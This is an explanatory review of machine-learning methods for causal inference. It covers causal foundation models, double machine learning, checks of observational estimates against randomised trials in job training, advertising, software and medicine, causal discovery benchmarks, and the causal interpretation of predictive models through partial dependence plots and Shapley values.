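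Ma and colleagues report that CausalFM estimated individual effects more accurately than CausalPFN and Do-PFN on ten simulated datasets, with an error of 0.515 against 0.557 and 0.586. On data based on a job-training study, with outcomes they simulated, the errors were 0.478, 0.528 and 0.482 respectively. These leads are small relative to the standard deviations, which are between 0.16 and 0.20. In the front-door setting, the errors were 0.847 for CausalFM, 0.889 for a neural network combined with the front-door formula, and 1.274 for Do-PFN.

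Stith and colleagues ran all three models on a different semi-synthetic version of the job-training study, made with RealCause. Its two comparison groups come from the American household surveys CPS and PSID. The researchers compared the models with standard methods, including double machine learning and the *T-learner*, which fits one model to treated people and another to untreated people and subtracts their predictions. They automatically tuned each component of the standard methods for up to 15 minutes.

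| Method | Error in individual effects, CPS / PSID (thousands of dollars) | Relative error in the average effect, CPS / PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 / 14.00 | 17% / 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 / 20.20 | 88% / 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 12.34 / 22.27 | 94% / 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 9.04 / 13.65 | 28% / 4% | 30 minutes |
| Double machine learning | 9.96 / 15.45 | 34% / 29% | 30 minutes |

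Without training on these data, CausalPFN was nearly as accurate as a carefully tuned T-learner and took a hundredth of the time. Do-PFN and CausalFM recovered only a small part of the average effect, with nearly identical errors in both groups. Stith and colleagues interpret this as a systematic pull towards zero. For the average effect alone, an older technique that gives more weight to people whose treatment was unusual for someone like them had errors of 15 and 8 per cent, lower than those of all three networks.

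CausalFM therefore came first in its developers' test and last among the three in this one, although both tests start from the same study. One of the review's three authors also helped to develop CausalPFN. More importantly, RealCause generates outcomes from the measured variables alone, so unconfoundedness, which CausalPFN's prior assumes, holds by construction. The benchmark measures how well a network estimates an effect when that assumption holds. Since RealCause was so erratic on the infant-health data, a small gap in this ranking shouldn't count for much.

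*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) simulates each world once and then gives each method different columns of the data. In every world, a confounder affects both treatment and outcome, and the treatment works entirely through a mediator. One view of the data includes the confounder. Another hides it but includes the mediator, a third includes an instrument, and a fourth has two noisy proxies for the confounder. The true effects are the same in all four views, so any change in a method's score comes from which variables it is given.

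Across 40 worlds, no causal foundation model was best in all four views of the data. CausalFM had the lowest error when the data included an instrument. In the other three views, the lowest error came from TabPFN, which has no causal training, combined with a formula that the researchers chose because they knew the causal structure. The comparison puts CausalPFN and Do-PFN at a disadvantage, because they received instruments and stand-ins as ordinary columns and had no way of learning their roles. But the same limitation applies to any user who relies on the model to identify those roles.

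Jung and colleagues then altered the simulated worlds. In one version, they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, which does not change any treatment effect, but CausalPFN's estimates changed. In another, they doubled the treatment effect, and Do-PFN's estimates did not change to match. A single accuracy score would not have distinguished these two failures.

Another test used an effect that must be zero. In a randomised trial, the treatment can't change anything measured before it began, so a method that reports an effect on earlier earnings is wrong. On data from an Illinois experiment with bonuses for finding work, the mean squared errors were 0.0016 for CausalFM, 0.0051 for CausalPFN and 0.1249 for Do-PFN. CausalFM's low error is weak evidence of accuracy, because its estimates were too close to zero on the job-training benchmark, and a method that nearly always estimates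 almost no effect will do well whenever the true effect is zero. CausalPFN's record is more persuasive, because its errors were fairly small here and it also recovered most of a large effect on the job-training benchmark.

### Where the prior theory went

Stith and colleagues compare two short algorithms. The one for a traditional causal estimator starts with specifying assumptions, while the one for a causal foundation model has a single step that turns data into an estimate. They think this could help non-experts. It could also mislead them, because somebody already specified the assumptions in the code that generates the simulated training data, and a user who downloads the finished network may never read that code.

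Models trained on simulated data still rely on causal assumptions, but in a different form. An analyst who draws a causal graph commits herself to particular arrows, whereas a prior can spread its probability over many graphs and let the data favour some of them wherever the graphs imply different observations. Do-PFN replaces subject-matter assumptions, such as those about a particular drug, with general assumptions about how causes behave, so the user needs to know less. CausalPFN saves the user the work of estimation but doesn't reduce what she must know for identification, since she still has to believe that she has measured every confounder and included no column the treatment affects.

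Recent studies that Stith and colleagues summarise show the prior's influence on actual estimates:

- Valentyn Melnychuk and colleagues found that some existing models give biased estimates of average effects, apparently because their training worlds contain too little confounding. They propose a correction that adjusts the network's forecast afterwards.
- Francisco Mourao and colleagues simulated realistic medical studies and found signs that CausalPFN's ranges contain the true effect less often than they should, though they may not have applied the recalibration its developers recommend.
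- Junha Ham and colleagues studied the errors that arise when a user includes a variable measured after the treatment, like the blood-pressure column, and proposed a way to filter such columns out.
- Francesco Montagna and colleagues examined a network trained to output causal graphs. It did poorly on kinds of causal structure missing from its training, and did better after training on a wider variety.

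The first result is especially awkward because it suggests that a slightly wrong prior may do harm even in a dataset of 50,000 people. A network trained on data with almost no strong confounding may not correct for it fully, even when the confounder is one of the dataset's columns and the effect is identifiable. Better training can in principle fix this estimation error, but it cannot fix the average of −10 and +15. Stith and colleagues say that nobody has yet published research on how good the priors of causal foundation models are.

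Arik Reuter and colleagues built a model that lets the user supply some of the theory as partial information about a causal graph, such as a list of which variables are direct or indirect causes of which others. An analyst might know only that age can't be an effect of the drug. For the 800 people, that fact would rule out the blood-pressure and appointment stories, though it wouldn't exclude a hidden confounder. In the team's experiments, supplying such partial information made estimates considerably more accurate, which suggests that the network does need some prior theory.

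The alternative is to supply more data of a different kind. *CIDER-FM* (Gao, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on observational data together with *surrogate experiments*, which change some variable other than the treatment of interest. Suppose researchers can't assign the drug, but they can set Z. If Z works as age does in the first story, setting it to 1 for everyone would raise the share of people taking the drug from 50 to 75 per cent. If Z is an effect of the drug, the share would stay at 50 per cent. The researchers can therefore tell which of the two effects to believe without assigning the drug.

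Gao and colleagues prove that, averaged over the prior, adding such experiments can't make an ideal forecast less accurate, and makes it more accurate whenever the results would change the forecast. They report that their trained network, which only approximates the ideal forecast, also predicted better with experimental data than without. The network doesn't need a causal graph as input, but each dataset needs a label that states which variables the experimenters set and, for every row, the value they chose.

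## Comparisons with experiments

The hardest test of a causal estimate from ordinary records is to compare it with the result of a randomised trial of the same treatment. Researchers have made such comparisons for job training, advertising, software updates and medicines. Many of the recent ones use double machine learning.

### Double machine learning

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, designed the method for cases where the measured variables are too many, or their influence too irregular, for ordinary regression. The journal version came out in 2018. Their leading example is the *partially linear model*:

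Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Y is the outcome, D the treatment and X the measured variables, of which there may be hundreds. The functions g and m can have any shape. U is noise that averages zero for any values of X and D, and V is noise that averages zero for any value of X. The analyst wants to estimate θ, the change in the outcome per unit of treatment. It is a causal effect only if treatment is unconfounded given X.

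An analyst could use a learner to estimate g, the influence of X on the outcome, then subtract the estimate from the outcome and regress what remains on the treatment. But learners with many inputs damp their estimates to avoid fitting noise, so some of X's influence stays in the outcome. Because the treatment also depends on X, the estimated treatment effect includes some of that influence. As the sample grows, this bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error, so the confidence intervals are misleading even in large samples.

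Chernozhukov and colleagues' remedy gives the learner two prediction tasks. It predicts the treatment from X, which estimates m(X), and it predicts the outcome from X without using the treatment, which estimates a function they call ℓ(X). Averaging the first equation over everyone with the same X gives ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation removes g:

Y − ℓ(X) = θ(D − m(X)) + U.

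So the analyst regresses the part of the outcome that X doesn't predict on the part of the treatment that X doesn't predict:

θ̂ = Σ (Dᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))(Yᵢ − ℓ̂(Xᵢ)) / Σ (Dᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))².

We can check this on the 800 people. Among those with Z = 1, 75 per cent took the drug and 72.5 per cent recovered. For takers, the treatment residual is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the average outcome residual is 0.70 − 0.725 = −0.025. For non-takers, the residuals are −0.75 and 0.075. The ratio of outcome residual to treatment residual is −0.1 in both groups, and also in both groups with Z = 0. The method therefore returns −10 points, as the adjustment formula does, and both are right only under the age story.

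With two hundred columns, neither prediction would be exact, but the bias in the estimate of θ depends on the product of their errors. If each prediction is off by about a tenth, on a scale where V has variance 1, the bias is around a hundredth, so the estimate can be good even when both predictions are mediocre.

The remaining danger is overfitting. If a learner memorised everybody's treatment, the treatment residuals would all be zero, leaving no variation from which to estimate θ. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore split the sample in half, fit the two predictions on one half, and calculate the residuals and θ on the other. They then swap the halves and average the two estimates, a procedure they call *cross-fitting*. In their simulations, a learner that overfitted slightly produced clearly biased estimates without the split and unbiased ones with it.

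### A hidden cause and a bad control

All of this concerns estimation. If a common cause is missing from X, the method converges on a wrong number. Let a hidden variable W, with variance 1, influence both the treatment and the outcome:

D = W + noise, Y = W + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The treatment has no effect. The covariance of D and Y is 1 and the variance of D is 2, so the estimated effect is 0.5. With 1,000 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. With a million, it runs from 0.498 to 0.502. If no column of X is related to W, double machine learning gives the same answer, however good the learner.

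Measuring W would improve the estimate. Adjusting for a measurement whose error has variance 1 lowers the estimate to 0.33, and adjusting for one whose error has variance 0.1 lowers it to 0.08.

Extra columns can also do harm. Let D, Y and a noise term be independent of one another, each with variance 1, and let Z = D + Y + noise. The treatment again has no effect. But for anyone whose Z and D we know, Z − D equals Y plus noise, so the best prediction of Y is half of that:

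E[Y | D, Z] = 0.5Z − 0.5D.

Adjusting for Z gives the treatment a coefficient of −0.5. But an analyst who chose variables by predictive power would include Z, because it predicts the treatment and raises the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains from zero to one half. Double machine learning with Z among the columns also converges on −0.5.

In *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) studied bad controls in a common form of double machine learning, which keeps the columns that predict either the treatment or the outcome. They simulated datasets of 1,000 people and 100 columns, with a true effect of 1. When the ten relevant columns were confounders, the bias was zero. When they were M-bias colliders, the bias was −0.12, about the same as for a simpler procedure that looks only at the outcome. The simpler procedure typically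 selected five of the ten bad columns, while double machine learning selected all ten because it also looks for predictors of the treatment, and bad controls often predict the treatment well.

A single bad column among the hundred caused a bias of −0.05. The bias was −0.13 if that column was a mediator that shared a hidden cause with the outcome, and −0.53 with ten such columns. The strong links that Hünermund and colleagues built into their simulations affect the size of the bias but not the direction of the problem, because nothing in the procedure distinguishes a confounder from a collider.

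Hünermund and colleagues also give a real example, the gap between men's and women's wages in the United States. The economists Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn had adjusted for some 50 characteristics but left out marital status, because it probably responds to women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues added it to the variables the algorithm could choose from, the algorithm selected it in all six survey years, and the estimated gap for 2011 rose from 12.7 to 15.0 per cent. No experiment shows which figure is closer to the truth, so preferring the smaller one depends on accepting the argument for leaving out marital status.

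They conclude that it is circular to justify unconfoundedness by pointing to the method's ability to handle many columns, because the method already assumes unconfoundedness. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) likewise leaves the researcher to argue from theory that no important confounder is missing and that every included column belongs there. The method is still a good way to learn the shape of the confounders' influence once an analyst has settled on a short list of them.

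### Job training

The tradition of checking estimates against trials goes back to the economist Robert LaLonde. In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of work experience to people with very poor job prospects, chosen at random from the eligible applicants. LaLonde kept the participants but replaced the trial's control group with people from two household surveys, the CPS and PSID, to test whether the statistical methods of 1986 could recover the trial's result, a gain in yearly earnings of $886 for men and $851 for women. Many of his estimates were large and negative, and tests of how well a model fitted the data gave little help in choosing a better one.

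The survey groups were very different from the participants. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in the CPS group and $19,000 in the PSID group. Most economists therefore now begin by checking *overlap*, meaning that the data contain similar untreated people for each kind of treated person. They discard cases without a counterpart, a step called trimming.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba obtained much better results on a subset of LaLonde's men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. Using only comparable survey members, they came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for this subset. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with ten estimators, including double machine learning. With the CPS group, the raw difference in earnings was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and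 several were near $1,794. After trimming, they all clustered around the corresponding trial estimate of $1,911.

Imbens and Xu don't consider this a success for modern methods. With the PSID group, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After trimming, they were similar but all negative, while the trial result for the same kind of men was $306. The margins of error were wide, however. On LaLonde's original male sample, which lacks 1974 earnings, most modern estimates were also negative. The CPS comparison for Dehejia and Wahba's subset was the exception.

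They also ran a *placebo test*, estimating the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The trial data gave an effect near zero, as they should, but with the survey groups all ten estimators found large negative effects. The test required leaving 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so the failure may show only that 1975 earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis does include. Even so, it doesn't support the view that the remaining covariates account for all the confounding.

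Estimates for particular kinds of men were less accurate than the averages. Estimated effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the CPS comparison, even though its average was about right.

Agreement among ten estimators is weak evidence that their estimates are correct, because they all estimate the same adjusted difference between two groups. They estimate that difference well when the groups overlap well, but if the men in the trial also differed from the survey members in some unrecorded way, all ten estimates are wrong by about the same amount. The benchmark that Stith and colleagues ran on these data does not show whether the estimates are correct, because it uses simulated earnings and never compares a network's estimate with the experimental result.

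### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde's data cover a few hundred trainees and about ten variables. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 advertising experiments, with 7.9 billion observations and more than 5,000 features of users and campaigns. In each experiment, Facebook had randomly withheld an advertisement from a control group. The researchers set that group aside and compared eligible users who saw the advertisement with eligible users who didn't. This put them in the same position as an advertiser without an experiment.

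Facebook's system decides who sees an advertisement through auctions that consider how likely each user is to respond. People who see an advertisement for shoes are therefore more likely to buy shoes even without it. Gordon and colleagues tried to remove this difference with double machine learning and with a matching method that compares users with the same estimated chance of seeing the advertisement. Both methods used deep neural networks. The results are median *lifts*, the increase in responses as a percentage of what would have happened without the advertisement.

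| Outcome | Trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did much better than matching, but its estimates were still three to five times too high. In three quarters of the comparisons, its estimate differed from the trial's by more than chance would explain. For late steps such as purchases, the typical error was 57 percentage points, over ten times the typical effect. In about a fifth of cases, its estimate was further from the trial's than the raw comparison was.

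Gordon and colleagues found no consistent relation between how well the outcome network predicted responses and how close double machine learning came to the trial result. The type of campaign mattered more, with smaller errors when an advertiser was looking for new customers than when it was pursuing people who had already shown interest.

They call this "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". The auction uses information about each user when a page loads, and Facebook doesn't keep most of it. An analyst would need those records for each auction to reconstruct why one user saw the advertisement and a similar user didn't. Nobody has rerun the 663 comparisons with the missing records, so it's a conjecture that they would fix the error. They do mention a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that had bid-by-bid data from a purpose-built advertising system and matched the result of its trial.

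### One update, two outcomes

A comparison at Microsoft separates the contributions of the learner and the data better than the earlier studies do. In December 2022 the company switched on a new Windows feature for a random sample of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) estimated the feature's effects from the users who could choose and checked the estimates against the random sample. Both samples cover the same two weeks and the same kinds of machine, so overlap is much less of a problem than in the job-training data.

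They looked at the outcome that the feature was meant to change and at a general measure of performance. For the general measure, the choice of learner made a large difference. After trimming, the margins of error for all five estimators included the trial's result, even for plain linear regression. When they varied the learner inside the double machine learning step, learners that predicted better almost always gave better causal estimates. Flexible learners left at their default settings sometimes did no better than the raw difference between users and non-users.

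No observational method recovered the trial's result for the outcome that the feature was meant to change. In the trial, the feature lowered the outcome's probability by 43 per cent. The best observational estimate was 54 per cent, hardly different from the raw comparison. The columns, which Microsoft collects for general purposes, barely predicted this outcome among people who had the feature. Young and Dillon suspect that an unrecorded cause affects both the outcome and the decision to switch the feature on. Both analyses used the same computers, columns and learners, but they differed in whether the columns happened to contain the right confounders.

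Young and Dillon used a standard check, calculating how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reduce each estimate to zero. The confounder would need to explain only 1.3 per cent of the remaining variation in treatment and outcome for the general measure, but about 75 per cent for the other outcome. An analyst without the trial would therefore have trusted the estimate for the other outcome, which was wrong, and doubted the accurate one for the general measure. The check tests whether an effect could be zero, so a large effect passes easily even if its size is wrong. The observational data did rank groups of users correctly by how strongly the feature affected them, which might be enough for deciding whom to offer it to first.

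In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Netflix in which a language model sets up the analysis, fixed code computes the estimates and the model reviews the diagnostics. They tested it on the job-training data. Because the $1,794 result is well known, they resampled the data, renamed the columns and shifted the participants' earnings so that a memorised answer would be wrong. The estimates followed the shift, which suggests that the model was analysing the data rather than recalling the published result.

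The typical error was 19 per cent with the CPS group and 52 per cent with the PSID group. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much worse when it could write its own code, even with instructions to use double machine learning, and its errors were often larger than the effect. Stronger models have appeared since and may need less support. The system's most useful result may be that its reviewing step did not certify the estimate in 19 of 20 runs on the PSID data, because too few survey members resembled the trainees. But that check concerns overlap, which is visible in the data, and its designers drew on decades of research about this dataset.

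### Drug trials

Medicine has many trials to compare with, and the main lesson is about study design. In *target trial emulation*, researchers write the protocol of the trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, what the alternative treatment is and the day follow-up starts, and then select patient records to match it.

The day from which survival is counted can matter more than any adjustment. Suppose patients fill a prescription about three months after diagnosis, and an analyst counts survival from diagnosis. Anyone who died earlier never filled the prescription, so everyone in the treated group survived those months by definition, and the drug will seem to save lives even if it does nothing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite Swedish researchers who studied when to start dialysis. A trial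 had found that the timing made little difference to deaths. An analysis that followed the trial's design agreed with it, but conventional analyses with timing errors of this kind pointed in the opposite direction.

The largest coordinated effort is RCT-DUPLICATE. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* describes how the project's researchers picked 32 trials that mattered to drug regulators and that they thought they could imitate with insurance claims. They combined results from three American claims databases. The correlation between their estimates and the trials' was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design they could follow most closely, though they separated out this group only after seeing the results.

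Rachel Heyard and colleagues later found that three features accounted for much of the disagreement. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where claims databases don't record drugs. Some made patients stop an existing medicine on entry, which doctors rarely do. In others, the drug took a long time to work, and patients outside trials often stop taking it before then. The first is a gap in the records, but in the other two cases the trial and the emulation measured different things, so both could be right.

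Wang, Tang and colleagues combined 106 pairs of randomized trials and their emulations, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE, drawn from 49 studies. The correlation between trial and emulated estimates was 0.58 overall, but 0.83 for the 62 pairs with closely matched designs. The emulated estimate was within 20 per cent of the trial's in 59 per cent of pairs. On average, emulations neither exaggerated nor understated effects. Studies that linked several kinds of record agreed with the trials more closely than studies of claims data alone. Matching and more elaborate statistical adjustments did about equally well.

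These figures may overstate how well the method works. In every pair, the trial's result was public before the emulation, and only 17 of the 49 studies had registered a protocol. Researchers who know the trial's result may unintentionally adjust an analysis until it agrees, or decide not to publish one that doesn't. Lars Hemkens and colleagues earlier compared trials with studies of routine health data that came out before them. Those studies overestimated the benefit for mortality by about 31 per cent. Few of them would have followed a trial-like protocol, so the gap partly reflects weaker designs, but it also suggests how much knowing the result might help researchers match it.

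Better learners have reduced error in these comparisons, sometimes by a lot. On Facebook, replacing matching with double machine learning removed about three fifths of the excess in the median lift for early steps. At Microsoft, careful tuning turned a biased estimate into a correct one. But none of the learners corrected for a missing confounder, and several of the worst errors disappeared only when researchers changed whom they compared, what they measured or when they started counting.

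### Causal discovery against real interventions

All of these studies estimate one effect of a known treatment. Discovery algorithms try to find which variables cause which others, so a single trial is not much of a test of them. To test them, researchers need a system with many variables in which somebody has intervened on several.

The standard example comes from immune cells. In 2005 Karen Sachs and colleagues measured eleven signalling molecules in individual human T-cells under nine conditions, seven of which used chemicals to activate or block a specific molecule. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* reports that the Sachs team's algorithm produced a causal graph with 17 arrows, of which 15 were well known to biologists and two had some support in earlier studies. It missed three known arrows and drew no false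 ones. The team also tested the arrow from the protein ERK to the protein AKT in the laboratory. *CausalTrail* reports that stimulating ERK raised the activity of AKT and left a third protein, PKA, unchanged, as the graph implied.

This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that passive data are enough, because most of the conditions were interventions. It is also a shaky standard for judging other algorithms. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* lists the disputes: the chemicals may have affected molecules other than their targets, cell signalling may contain loops, some causes went unmeasured, and the agreed network doesn't fit the experimental data well. *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning* reports that a different algorithm, run on data from the same cells, ranked a true arrow above a false one about 65 per cent of the time, where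 guessing would give 50. Adding the interventional data did not improve this.

*CausalBench* (2022) used more than 400,000 samples from experiments that perturbed genes in single cells. Methods that used the interventions did no better than those that ignored them, and methods based on causal theory did no better than others. In theory, interventions should determine causal directions that observation can't, so the algorithms or the measurements are probably at fault.

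*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* helps to explain this. On simulated genes, causal algorithms reconstructed the network well under good conditions. When the researchers combined larger networks with realistic structure and measurement noise, two simpler methods did better. One, GRNBoost2, ranks genes by how useful they are for predicting another gene. The other compares a gene's average activity with and without an intervention, which amounts to reading the result directly from the experiment. For real cells, nobody has a reliable list of the true causal links, and the available scores can count an indirect effect as a direct one.

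*The Causal Chambers* (2024) avoids this problem by using two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors and a light tunnel with light sensors and a camera. Their builders know which part affects which, and can set the parts themselves and record what follows. In one configuration, a controller adjusts the fans to keep the air pressure constant. This resembles Cartwright's thermostat, so researchers can test discovery algorithms on the kind of system she warned about.

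Two studies scored algorithms on the chambers, the Sachs data and other public datasets. In *CausalArena* (2026), the ranking of methods on simulated data did not carry over to the real data. Adding interventional records improved the scores of four methods, left two almost unchanged and lowered one. *TabCausal* (2026) reports that its own network, pretrained on many simulated systems, had the best overall score for recovering arrows. Both studies averaged over only 13 datasets, seven of which include interventions. For the other six, such as one on the age of abalone, they scored the algorithms against a published graph, so a good score there means agreement with other people's causal beliefs.

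### From a tested case to an untested one

People want these comparisons mostly to help with cases where nobody can run a trial. After an observational estimate agrees with an experiment, a researcher may apply the same method elsewhere.

Agreement with a trial may not show that an observational estimate is accurate. If a trial of the drug from the 800-person example had 400 people in each group, and 45 per cent recovered with the drug and 55 per cent without it, its estimate would be −10 points, with a margin of error from about −17 to −3. An observational estimate of −5 would count as agreement, though it would be wrong by half the effect if the true effect were −10. Two errors may also offset each other. If a hidden confounder adds four points and faulty records subtract four, the estimate will match the trial in that hospital but not in one with better records.

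Even exact agreement shows only that the bias was small in the tested case. Using the method in a new case requires assuming that the bias is small there too. That is a claim about how people in the new case come to be treated, and the first trial has no data on that. In the Microsoft study, the method was right about one outcome and wrong about another on the same computers, so the assumption can fail even when only the outcome changes.

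Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a common procedure in which researchers check an emulation against a trial, then apply the same design to people whom trials leave out, such as pregnant women, the very old or patients with several illnesses. This is more reasonable than having no check, but confounding may be worse in these groups than among the trial's patients, because doctors often have particular reasons for giving them a drug or withholding it. Researchers have built tools that compare trial and observational estimates subgroup by subgroup to find where they differ. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) surveys these tools and notes that Jake Fawkes and colleagues have proved limits on how far a trial can validate or refute an observational finding.

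A long series of comparisons is more informative than a single one because it gives an error rate for a type of study. An analyst at Facebook can expect double machine learning to overstate an advertisement's effect, often severely, and can discount its estimates. Someone who emulates a drug trial with good records, a similar alternative drug and a clearly recorded outcome can expect to come fairly close to the trial's result. She still has to judge whether her study is similar enough to those in the series, and the selection of trials makes this harder. RCT-DUPLICATE selected questions that suited its data, and a question that has never had a trial may not suit the data available.

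Researchers can sometimes do without an experimental benchmark if they know enough about how the treatment was assigned. Imbens and Xu reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players on how winning affects later earnings. The size of a prize is mostly luck, although people who buy more tickets win more, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. The survey recorded earnings for the six years before the win. After adjusting for earnings in the earlier of those years, Imbens and Xu found no sign that prize size was related to earnings in the remaining years before the win. This makes the same comparison after the win credible without a trial.

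## How predictive models are read as causal in practice

Researchers compare few machine-learning estimates with trials. Much more often, they train a model to predict something, look at which inputs it relies on, and draw conclusions about what to do. These conclusions can be wrong even when the predictions are accurate, as a model of pneumonia deaths shows.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one system learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate to below average. *Intelligible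 Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that their risk is lower only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

The harm would come from acting on the forecast. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatics and 11 per cent of other patients die under the usual care, but 20 per cent of asthmatics would die if doctors sent them home. The model correctly forecasts 5 per cent for an asthmatic, so the hospital counts her among its safest patients and sends her home, where her risk is 20 per cent. The records include few asthmatics who stayed at home, so more records of the same kind would hardly help.

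Asthma's total effect under the hospitals' existing practice could well have been protective, because asthma led to intensive care (a mediator), which saved lives. But to decide how to treat an asthmatic, the hospital needed to know what would happen if it changed her care, and the model's inputs didn't include the level of care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, they assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although they knew how to correct the networks for asthma, they worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also get prompt treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home.

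Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It scored 0.857 on the same measure, slightly above a random forest's 0.846, and anybody can inspect its curves. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

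An expert can delete a curve or redraw it by hand, but the curves don't show which ones need correcting. The researchers knew from medicine that the asthma curve needed correcting and that the curve for cancer, which raises the risk, didn't. They would probably have missed a misleading curve that matched their expectations. Deleting the asthma curve also doesn't give the right answer. In the invented example, asthmatics would then get the same 11 per cent forecast as other patients, still far below 20 per cent.

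### Partial dependence plots

Most accurate models have no separate curves, so researchers use tools that change a model's inputs and record how the forecasts respond. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced one such tool, the *partial dependence plot*, in 2001. For the drug in the 800-person table, it works like this:

1. Fit a model. Its forecasts of recovery are 70 per cent with the drug and 80 without it when Z = 1, and 20 with the drug and 30 without it when Z = 0.
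2. Change everyone's drug entry to "yes", leave Z alone, and average the 800 forecasts. Half are 70 and half are 20, so the average is 45.
3. Change everyone's drug entry to "no" and average again. Half the forecasts are 80 and half are 30, so the average is 55.
4. Plot the two averages. The line falls by 10 points.

These are the same figures as the adjustment formula gave. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, show that this is no accident. Let g be the fitted model, x the value of the input we are interested in, and c the values of all the other inputs. The partial dependence is

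PD(x) = Σ_c g(x, c) P(c).

If the other inputs meet the back-door criterion, the adjustment formula holds with c in place of Z. Multiplying both sides of it by y and summing over y turns the probabilities into averages:

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_c E[Y | x, c] P(c).

A good predictive model g approximates E[Y | x, c], the average outcome among people with those inputs. Replacing E[Y | x, c] with g makes the right-hand side identical to the partial dependence. Friedman averaged over the whole population because the plot then recovers an input's own contribution when the model is a sum or product of separate parts, and he did not derive the plot from a causal argument.

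Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading. The model must predict well, so that its predictions are close to the true average outcome for given inputs. The analyst must know enough about the causal structure to show that the back-door criterion holds. She also needs a suitable way to display the result, such as a partial dependence plot. The causal knowledge is the hardest to get, because the plot adjusts for every other input in the model, and the criterion fails if the input of interest affects any of them.

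The plot is the same whether Z is age or blood pressure, but the −10 it shows is the drug's total effect only if Z is age. If Z is blood pressure, an analyst could get the correct total effect, +15, by refitting the model without Z, but she would have to know that the drug affects Z.

A plot can also be right for one input and wrong for another in the same model. Suppose again that Z is age and that nothing confounds its relation with the drug or recovery. The plot for age shows an average forecast of 75 per cent if everyone were under sixty and 25 per cent if everyone were older, a gap of 50 points. But younger people also take the drug more often, which lowers their recovery rate, so the total effect of being younger is 72.5 − 27.5 = 45 points.

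Zhao and Hastie found a larger discrepancy in data on 506 areas around Boston. Houses further from the main employment centres cost more, but when Zhao and Hastie varied only the distance, the forecast price fell as distance increased. Both can be true because areas near the centres may have more crime, for example, and buyers may still pay more for a central house when crime and everything else are equal. The raw comparison is closer to the total effect of location, and the forecast with other inputs held fixed is closer to its direct effect.

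In data on 398 car models, Zhao and Hastie found that different learning algorithms led to opposite conclusions about whether acceleration raises or lowers fuel economy. They treat their causal assumptions as subjective judgements and recommend using plots of the fitted models to suggest hypotheses, which a trial or a carefully designed observational study should then test.

### Shapley scores

Partial dependence plots are less common than scores based on *Shapley values*. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* reviewed 76 papers that used explanation methods on health records. Of these, 63 used SHAP, the best-known Shapley-based method, and 8 used partial dependence plots.

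Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In a predictive model, they divide the difference between one person's forecast and the average forecast among the inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each addition changes the forecast, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

One person with Z = 1 who took the drug has a forecast of 70 per cent, against an average of 50. To calculate a forecast from only some of her inputs, the analyst has to fill in the others, drawing them either from all 800 people or only from people with the same values for the inputs already included.

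| Inputs added | Missing inputs drawn from everyone | Missing inputs drawn from people who share the added ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Drug only | 45 | 57.5 |
| Z only | 75 | 72.5 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |
| **Score for the drug** | **−5** | **+2.5** |
| **Score for Z** | **+25** | **+17.5** |

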